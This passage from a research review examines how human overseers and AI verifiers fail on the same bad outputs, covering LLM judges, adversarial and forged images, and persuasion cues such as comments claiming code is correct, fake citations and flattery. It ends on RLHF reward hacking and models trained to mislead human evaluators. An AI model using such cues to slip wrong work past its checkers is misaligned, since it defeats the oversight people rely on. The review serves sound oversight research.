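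For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If their free-text answers were about as accurate, the judge must have accepted at least half of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B and at least a third of those from Llama-3.1-70B.

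Choosing a judge from another developer should therefore help, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that errors were correlated even between judges from different vendors, and stayed correlated when each judge was replaced with its vendor's more expensive version.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to pair models from different families, where a family is a line of related models such as Llama or Qwen. They had 15 models from five families judge the same claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. For this comparison they read each model's verdict from its internal activity using a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones. With one kind of probe, φ was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs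 from different families, but joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, φ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint false acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit is small because changing families mainly affects the part of joint failure that comes from correlation, not the part expected from independent errors. The table leaves out two of the five families because each contained only one model, and those models were less accurate than average, which put the cross-family pairs at a disadvantage.

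| Share of false claims | Same family, first probe | Different families, first probe | Same family, second probe | Different families, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Excess from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Even the one-point gain with the first probe disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

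Greater accuracy helped more. At the same overall rate of "true" verdicts, joint false acceptance was 13.3% with the models' own answers and 9.1% with the first probe. The checks' errors were at least as correlated with each other when the probe was used, so the improvement came from each check making fewer mistakes.

All these model-to-model results concern ordinary errors. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims from existing datasets. They suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another model wrote.

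### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are false. They use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must have accepted the same false claim.

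The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor. The rate of joint false acceptance can't be lower than this, but it can be higher. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The floor is 6%, but the actual rate is 10%. In some or all of the other four pairs, both models may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as two correct judgements.

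Using the same verdicts more cleverly cannot raise the floor. If two models agree that one claim in a pair is true and the other false, they are either both right or both wrong, and their answers are the same either way.

The share of joint false acceptances that the floor accounts for depends on the models. It was 71–98% with the models' own answers, mainly because they tended to answer yes to everything, and 30–78% after the researchers corrected for that tendency. After this correction, 8–37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted on three of the datasets were false, and the floor could prove this for only 2–11%.

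The method also needs well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept both are correct, but the floor still includes one mistake.

Confidence can help find some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. Among the most doubtful tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. This may not hold for deception, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was so uninformative there.

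The same test should work with a person and a model, although nobody in these studies tried it. Different people would have to judge the two claims in a pair, since anyone who saw both would notice the contradiction. Even then, the test would mostly catch judges who accept claims too readily. A successful lie usually makes people believe one claim and reject its opposite, so if it fooled both the person and the model, their answers would be consistent and the test would miss it.

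## Altered and forged images shown to people and to image models

None of the safety-oversight studies used deceptive material optimised to fool both a person and a model. Some image research comes closer. Researchers have altered photographs until image classifiers misread them, then tested whether people misread them too. More recently, people and multimodal models (language models that also accept images) have judged the same forged photographs of damaged goods, receipts and other everyday evidence.

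### Photographs altered to mislead classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" and "dog". Small, carefully calculated changes to the pixels can make it choose the wrong category, while the picture looks almost unchanged to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Changes calculated for one network often mislead others. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also mislead people.

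The changes were meant to make networks give one particular wrong answer for each picture, such as classifying a cat as a dog. In the main test, no pixel changed by more than 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The changes were visible, but people with enough time could generally still tell what the picture showed. The changes worked between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of picture, on two networks that had not been used to calculate them.

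Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut short their visual processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

To test whether people made more mistakes on altered pictures simply because noise makes any picture harder to recognise, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures with the same changes flipped upside down before being added. These contained the same amount of noise but misled the two test networks no more than 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbages, and borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data, and puts the average increase in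 errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another test, with changes of up to 40 levels, neither of the two answers offered was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, they more often than not chose the one that the alteration favoured. The changes therefore influenced which wrong answer people gave, rather than only spoiling the picture.

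The effect persisted when people could look at the pictures for as long as they liked. They misclassified 13.5% of altered cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% with a control alteration. This 4.6-point gap is within the range estimated for brief viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arose because the changes hid important parts of the animal. The same kind of alteration had misled the two test networks on 87% and 89% of cats and dogs. Given the human error rate, at most about 13.5% of these pictures could have fooled both a network and a person with unlimited time.

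### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Early studies differed on how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably predict the label a machine would give an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when the choice of images and answer options was controlled for. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. A person can also guess the machine's label correctly without being fooled by the image.

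Veerabadran and colleagues made much subtler changes, of at most 2 to 16 levels per pixel, and used a design that made guessing less of a problem. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side. They had no time limit and chose the version that looked more like a given object.

In the first of these experiments, both versions showed the object in question, such as a cat, but one was altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. The second used a picture of something else and compared an alteration towards "cat" with a mirror image of the same alteration. In the third, one version was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the question alternated between cats and trucks. People's choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

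People's choices followed the networks slightly more often than chance. On average, they did so 53% to 55% of the time in the first experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. Even changes of two levels had a measurable effect. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the version the alteration favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to calculate the alteration.

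These choices were preferences rather than mistakes, since there is no correct answer to which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. Participants made few errors when they classified a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 levels. The experiments show that people and networks share a sensitivity, but not that both would accept the same bad output. A bias this small would matter mainly when a person was already undecided, or when a great many people saw the same picture.

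### Why the effect carries over to people

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to complex statistical patterns in natural images, such as how edges and textures fit together. Both people and networks rely on these patterns, so an alteration that disturbs them can influence both.

Researchers compared two network designs to test whether the effect could be explained by similarities between the networks' wiring and the brain's. Convolutional networks analyse small patches of a picture and combine the results, roughly as the brain's visual system does. Self-attention networks can directly compare distant parts of a picture and are not modelled on the brain in this way. Alterations from both designs influenced people in the expected direction. Participants who had to choose between the two favoured the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. Those alterations followed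 the edges in a picture more closely, and people tended to prefer versions with stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16). A close resemblance to the brain's wiring therefore cannot be the main reason the effect transfers to people.

Altered images may affect people much less than networks for several reasons. The networks learned from still photographs and only to name what was in them, whereas people see a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyesight for many purposes. Most of these networks also process a picture in a single pass, while signals in the brain travel back and forth between visual areas. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this feedback may be why people who have time to look generally get such pictures right. They also raise the possibility that people with plenty of time are just as vulnerable, but to alterations that studying this kind of network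 cannot reveal.

### Networks whose mistakes are more like people's

Later work gives that possibility some support. Training a network on adversarial examples can make it robust to small changes. Misleading it then takes larger changes, which often look meaningful to people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to alter pictures of animals, then showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and had them choose from nine answers.

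With the largest alteration the study focused on, people's answers no longer matched the original picture about 90% of the time. When the alteration aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size calculated with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result does not depend on an extremely short glance, though nobody had unlimited time.

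It is less clear that these people were wrong. If most people see a cat in an altered picture of a dog, the picture may have become a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as correct, and noted that anyone trying to fool those people would need another standard of correctness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images altered to mislead the best robust networks often misled people too, at least in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small pictures. It concluded that the original labels of such images are a poor measure of a network's accuracy.

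Robust training may therefore improve the AI verifier while making its errors more correlated with the human overseer's, as fixing the AI-only weak spots did in the earlier invented example.

Robust networks still differ from people in many ways. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust networks on 1,008 generated pictures, each designed to make two of the networks confidently disagree. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers, and each of the four networks matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks, but a network that saw the pictures as people do could have scored about 86% while the others scored lower.

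A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with participants more often. Even robust networks therefore make many mistakes that a person would catch.

A human overseer may also have to judge whether someone has tampered with a picture, rather than what it shows. *SCOOTER* (2025) found that how noticeable an alteration was to people was largely unrelated to how many of four networks it fooled. An alteration that fools every network may still look suspicious to a person.

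### Forged photographs of evidence

People settling small disputes over refunds, insurance or faulty goods often have to decide whether a photograph is genuine. For *Can You Trust What You See?* (June 2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 real photographs of the kind used in such disputes and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every one, giving 1,200 forgeries. Joint false acceptance here means that both a person and a model call a forgery real.

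The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each judged ten real photographs and ten forgeries, knowing that some might be AI-generated. Four multimodal models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400 images. People were right 64.8% of the time and made errors about equally often on real and forged images. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they missed more than half of the forgeries.

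The first two columns of percentages in the table follow from the detection rates that Tan and colleagues published. The last column is the product of those two, a joint rate calculated by assuming independent errors rather than measured.

| Image generator | Forgeries people missed | Forgeries a model missed, on average | Both would miss if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 51.5% | 94.1% | 48.5% |
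| GPT-Image-1.5 | 47.5% | 85.2% | 40.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 49.0% | 80.2% | 39.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 37.6% | 59.7% | 22.4% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 16.9% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 55.9% | 25.5% |

About 48% of forgeries from the strongest generator would pass both checks even if the checks' errors were independent. This estimate is rough, partly because people made only about 220 judgements per generator, so the 51.5% could easily be off by six or seven points. The test conditions may also have made people more or less accurate than they would be at work. They were warned that forgeries were present, but they could not zoom in and had none of the documents or testimony that usually accompany evidence.

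The human miss rate is not unusual. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 people asked to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones were right only 54% of the time on a set of 120 chosen to be difficult.

### Weak correlation without protection

Tan and colleagues found that the correlation between people's and models' errors was only 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another. They therefore recommend combining human and AI review, along with technical records of where an image came from. Adding a person does help more than adding another model, but against the strongest generator, both checks miss so many forgeries (51.5% and 94.1%) that the correlation hardly matters. By the Fréchet bounds, between 45.6% and 51.5% of the forgeries would get past both, depending on how much the errors overlap.

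Passing both checks is also weak evidence that a photograph is real. The models accepted every real photograph and people accepted 64.2% of them, so 64.2% passed both checks. About 48% of the strongest generator's forgeries also passed both. If half of the submitted photographs were real and half came from that generator, only about 57% of the photographs that passed both checks would be real. The human check would also reject more than a third of the real photographs.

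The correlations come from 999 images that pool real photographs with forgeries from all six generators, but the joint failure formula requires a φ for bad outputs alone. Forgeries by Gemini-3-Pro-Image often fooled both people and models, while those by Qwen-Image-Plus rarely fooled either. Based on the figures in the table, this difference alone would give a φ of about 0.25 across all forgeries, even if human and model errors were independent within each generator's forgeries. Much of the measured correlation may therefore reflect differences in generator strength, so the pooled figure is of little use for estimating joint failures when a forger always uses the strongest generator.

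Differences in how hard each generator's forgeries are to detect also explain much of the agreement between models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of forgeries, whereas Tan and colleagues calculate that independent errors would give 9.9%. Multiplying the four models' miss rates separately for each generator, then averaging, gives about 29%. So roughly two thirds of the excess over 9.9% comes from some generators being harder than others, and the rest from models missing the same forgeries by a given generator.

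In the one measurement of people and models together, the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images. The other published percentages imply that the human majority was wrong on 25.6% and the model majority on 34.0%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 8.7%. No model ever rejected a real photograph, so every joint error must have been a forgery that both majorities accepted. The rate among forgeries alone is therefore higher than 15.2%, but the paper does not break it down by generator. Many forgeries had only one human judgement, so the human "majority" was often one person.

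### Different reasons for missing a forgery

The altered photographs exploited a weakness that people and the network share, but the forgeries seem to have fooled people and models for different reasons. Tan and colleagues argue that image generators have become good at avoiding the odd lighting and impossible structures that people look for. The models labeled an image fake only when the evidence was very strong.

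The models' confidence scores support this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash rates a random forgery as more likely to be fake than a random real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also do better than people, and only Qwen3-VL does worse. At least three of the models could therefore have caught more forgeries with a lower threshold for calling an image fake, but they would also have rejected some real photographs.

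Taken at face value, though, the confidence scores were misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. Sending people only the cases where a model was unsure would therefore have left most of its mistakes unchecked.

People and models also gave different reasons for their verdicts. People often relied on everyday experience. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would put the two on the same plate. All four models called the picture real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural lighting and textures. Experience could also mislead people, who rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of the creases and warping that are normal in printed paper. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) likewise found that people and AI-image detectors rely on different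 parts of the same picture.

More time did not obviously help people spot forgeries. Their fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds each and were 72.0% correct, while their slowest fifth took about two minutes each and were 60.6% correct. This is probably because difficult pictures took longer, not because thinking made people worse. But people still missed many of the forgeries after looking for two minutes.

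The altered photographs were optimised to fool neural networks, and any effect on people was a by-product. The forgeries were ordinary output from commercial generators, one image per description, with no selection for the most convincing. So neither set was optimised to fool both people and models. Someone who could choose among many forgeries would presumably do better than the table suggests.

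### Newer models and detectors

The models in the forged-evidence study are no longer the best available. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, some real and some made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3, and compared their results with those of 1,667 adults. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 correctly identified every AI-generated portrait but also misclassified 22.7% of the real ones as fake.

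People missed 19.6% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 19.7%, so only about 4% would fool both if their errors were independent. However, the portraits dated from July 2025 and were easier for people to detect than most of the forged evidence. People and models again partly agreed on which images were hard, since 15 of the 19 models, like people, found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to detect than Imagen 3's.

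Qwen3-VL-235B was tested in both studies. Its average accuracy across real and AI-generated images was 87.1% for the portraits but only 66.2% for the evidence photographs. Kim and colleagues had given it four labelled examples, which may have helped, and the pictures were very different. A model's score on one kind of forgery is a poor guide to its score on another.

Detectors built for AI-generated images have the same problem. Three older ones caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the forged evidence. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports average scores of about 83% to 87% on recent generators for detectors based on modern vision models, compared with 62% to 70% for older designs. Some earlier successes may have depended on irrelevant clues. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) found that UnivFD, which caught none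 of the forged evidence, did no better than chance when an image's file format no longer indicated whether it was real. The paper's new detector also does worse on the latest generators than on standard tests.

Making the AI verifier more accurate would help far more than making its errors overlap less with people's. If a detector missed only 15% of the forgeries by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and its errors were independent of people's, about 8% would get past both instead of 48%. If it kept the 94.1% miss rate but its errors overlapped with people's as little as possible, 45.6% would still get past both.

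## Persuasion and presentation cues tested on human and LLM judges

Someone who wants a false written answer to pass can cite an expert, sound certain or arrange it in a neat list. None of this makes the answer true, so researchers can alter only the presentation and see whether a judge's verdict changes. A typical test item in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) asks what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is a plain "nothing in particular", while the wrong one cites a 2021 paper as evidence that phones die.

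### The same flawed answers shown to people and models

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, each about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Judges saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Together, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons, as did each of two LLMs, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200.

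Wu and Aji summarised the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two answers have ratings RA and RB, the first has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as ½. The table applies this formula to the published ratings. A figure above 50% means that the judges tended to prefer the factually worse answer.

| Factually worse answer against better answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
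|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error against none, both long | 48% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Several minor errors, long, against correct but short | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Several major errors, long, against correct but short | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Several major errors against correct but ungrammatical, both long | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

The crowd workers and both models preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, while the experts were about evenly divided. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes how a preference for length could cause harm in a network control room, where an LLM judge might favour a long, vague troubleshooting guide over the one command that fixes the fault.

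Bad grammar had a different effect. Both models preferred answers with major factual errors to correct answers in poor English. One such error was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The experts strongly preferred the correct answers, while the crowd workers barely distinguished between the two kinds of answer. Whether human judges would have caught the models' mistake therefore depended on whether the judges were experts.

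GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the factual errors in a long answer but still ranked it above a short, correct one.

These are average preferences, and judges with the same average preference can still disagree about individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, was only 0.11 between crowd workers and GPT-4, compared with 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. If nobody had declared ties, the figures in the second row would mean that crowd workers and GPT-4 both preferred the worse answer in at least 24% of those comparisons. Crowd workers did declare ties, so the true minimum is lower. The ratings are also weak evidence about current models, which are far better at checking facts than these two were.

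### Lists, jargon and vague claims

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison with newer judges and tighter control over what changed. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as list formatting, technical jargon or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of original and altered answers. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the two versions.

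List formatting appealed to both people and models. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. If the 89.5% also holds for the reward models alone, people and reward models must both have preferred the list in at least roughly three quarters of pairs. This is unusually direct evidence of a shared preference, because both groups judged the same items. But choosing a list was not a false acceptance, because the lists were not wrong answers. Nobody tested how often list formatting would lead both people and models to accept a false answer.

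Jargon and vagueness mostly influenced the models rather than people. On these features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The LLM judges also favoured vague answers much more than people did, as well as answers that agreed with the user.

### Labels, citations and comments

Fake authority affects LLM judges inconsistently. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison of human and LLM judges by Chen and colleagues as showing that made-up citations can influence LLM judges. In a larger test, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a plausible citation raised the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave only from 5.84 to 5.86 out of 10, while a note that the answer had been "carefully revised" raised it to 6.61.

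Unfavourable labels had larger effects on the same judge. Its average fell to 4.28 when the answer came with a note that most reviewers disliked it, and to 5.05 when it came with complaints about missing sources. Describing the author as a known extremist lowered the average to 4.90, and describing the author as an LGBTQ+ advocate lowered it to 5.65. All seven judges in the study reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones, so such cues are more likely to make a judge reject good answers than accept bad ones.

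Xu, Li and colleagues also asked graduate students to compare 250 pairs of answers for each of four cues, including citations and the author's identity. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality, the average ratings were between 2.96 and 3.04. The researchers conclude that the cues did not influence people. But the students saw both versions together, so they could tell that the answer itself was the same. People might be less resistant if they saw one version at a time, as the LLM judges did and as a human overseer normally would.

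Moon and colleagues measured false acceptance directly. They collected one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 problems in each of five programming languages, then added comments or renamed variables without changing what the programs did. The table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that four LLM judges accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
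|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 19% | 17% |
| Comment calling the code correct | 49% | 48% | 35% | 42% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 39% | 40% | 19% | 17% |
| Long random variable names | 45% | 48% | 31% | 18% |

A bare claim of correctness swayed every judge, while a claim of expertise had little effect. Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict reduced the damage but did not remove it.

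The random names are surprising because they make code harder for a person to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that the models may mistake long names for sophistication and that human reviewers might react differently, but they did not test human reviewers. Some inputs win a model's approval even though a person would see at once that they are meaningless, so a human overseer who reads one should stop it.

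A trick that fools only the model can still increase joint failure if the rest of the output already fools the person. The comment calling the code correct raised Claude's false acceptance rate from 19.3% to 34.7%. If the comment didn't affect a human reviewer and the two judges' errors were independent, the joint false acceptance rate would rise by about 80%.

### Persuading a model and persuading a person

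In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested whether persuasive language would lead LLM judges to give wrong maths solutions higher marks. They took problems from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and checked the solutions by hand. Fourteen LLM judges marked each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasive language. The seven techniques included flattery, pity, appeals to an expert and claims that the judge had approved similar work before.

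All fourteen judges gave higher average marks under at least some conditions. In the detailed results for four of them, the appeal to past approval raised the average mark in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, with an average increase of 3.55% across those 22. The appeal to pity raised it in only seven. The largest increase from a single technique was 8%, when the average mark GPT-3.5 gave on one set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was less affected, but its average still rose by as much as 4.2%. Combining two techniques raised another judge's average on one benchmark by 10.6%.

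The success rate overstates these effects because it counts any increase in the average mark, however small. A rise of 0.1 on a five-point scale could mean that one solution in ten gained a whole mark, and the averages do not show how many solutions crossed a pass mark. Persuasion also lowered some averages. GPT-4o gave lower marks on five of the six benchmarks when a solution claimed an expert's approval, and on all six when it claimed that most people agreed.

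Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the judge often used the persuasive language in its justification.

People are also vulnerable to persuasive falsehoods. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others took it while chatting with a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

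| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quiz takers working alone | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |

Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as human persuaders' did. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

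The quiz takers became warier with experience. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their overall rate of following its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A human overseer who gets regular feedback might learn in the same way, but many overseers never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

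The two experiments show that LLM judges and people can each be swayed by persuasion, but they don't show both failing on the same items. The LLM judges read short appeals attached to mathematical solutions, while the people discussed quiz questions in a live chat. The first study measured changes in marks and the second measured changes in accuracy, so the 8% increase in marks and the 15-point fall in accuracy can't be meaningfully combined. To get human and model verdicts on the same items, an LLM judge could read the 3,414 recorded quiz conversations with Claude and choose an answer after each one.

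### Whether LLM ratings of persuasiveness match effects on people

Using a second model to play the human overseer would be cheaper still. In several evaluations of persuasiveness, an LLM already rates the arguments or plays the person being persuaded. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine such evaluations on the same fifteen models.

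GPT-4o agreed with people about which of two arguments was more persuasive in 77% of 211 comparisons. LLM ratings can therefore give a reasonable indication of which argument people will find convincing. But an earlier review found only mixed agreement between automated methods and human results on whether an argument changes what people believe or do.

The methods also produced different rankings of how persuasive the models were. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable methods was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the five strongest models, it was zero. Sampling noise explained little of the difference in rankings, but refusals explained some. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it persuaded the listening model 91% of the time, compared with a median of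 63% across models.

A low score can therefore reflect a model's refusal to deceive rather than an inability to do it. The listener was GPT-4.1 mini, so the 91% measures how vulnerable one model is, not how vulnerable people are. Simulated listeners may help researchers choose which arguments to test, but they can't replace the human verdicts needed to measure joint failure.

### Why some cues work on both

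Part of the shared preference for long answers may come from how researchers worded the question. The 2023 comparison instructed LLM judges to consider the level of detail, which usually increases with length. Wu and Aji tested this by asking judges to rate accuracy separately. On accuracy alone, the expected score implied by GPT-4's ratings for long answers with several minor errors against short correct ones fell from 65% to 28%. The figure for crowd workers was almost unchanged at 60%, and they had probably not checked the facts in either case.

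Confident wording may also sway both human and LLM judges. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than human persuaders did. In their statistical model, this accounted for about 1.5 of Claude's 7.6-point overall advantage. They did not vary the wording at random, so some other feature of Claude's writing may be responsible. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests LLM judges on confidently worded falsehoods, such as the "indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

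Hwang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may have picked up human habits of responding to flattery, effort or authority from human-written training text. They found that larger models were not reliably more resistant. This fits the idea that a better understanding of language makes a model easier to persuade, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

Xu, Li and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in LLM judges associated with particular cues. When they added one of these patterns while a judge was reading an unaltered answer, the judge's score changed as if the cue were present. Subtracting the pattern largely reversed the effect of a real cue. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The experiment helps explain how a cue changes a model's score, but not why the same cue might influence a person.

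The best-tested explanation is that reward models learn these preferences from human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one of two responses contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models preferred jargon much more strongly, which suggests that training can turn a slight human preference into a large bias. Training could therefore produce both weaknesses that models share with humans and weaknesses that only models have.

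The researchers trained the models further on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in general performance. This shows that training data can reduce such biases, though it doesn't prove that the original data caused them.

For lists, the same treatment increased the reward model's disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people liked lists too. A developer who judges a reward model by how often it agrees with people would conclude that the treatment had made it worse, even where a list had made a weak answer look better than it was.

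## Models trained for approval whose wrong answers convince evaluators

In the previous experiments, researchers chose the lists, labels and flattery that they added to answers. A model trained to earn approval can learn such cues without anyone choosing them. If the outputs that score well with the AI verifier also convince people, training can teach the model to fool both.

### How RLHF can reward a convincing mistake

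In RLHF, developers train a reward model on human raters' preferences between responses. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise uncertainty and brevity, so these preferences favour fluent, confident answers.

The reward model gives each response a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. Training fits the scores to raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. An answer's truth affects its score only through those choices, so if raters often choose wrong answers that cite evidence, citing evidence will raise the score.

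In one common version of the final stage, the language model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard question, all wrong. One cites an invented statistic and scores 6, while the others score about 3. The update makes the answer with the statistic more likely. Over many updates, the model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

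Whether people fall for the same outputs depends on what the reward model gets wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small LLM judge supplied the reward for a model solving maths problems. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's accuracy peaked early and it began to produce excessive brackets and HTML tags. A person is unlikely to find such formatting persuasive, but might well believe an invented statistic.

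### A test with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models for approval makes their wrong answers more convincing to people. They used a reading task and a programming task, both with known correct answers.

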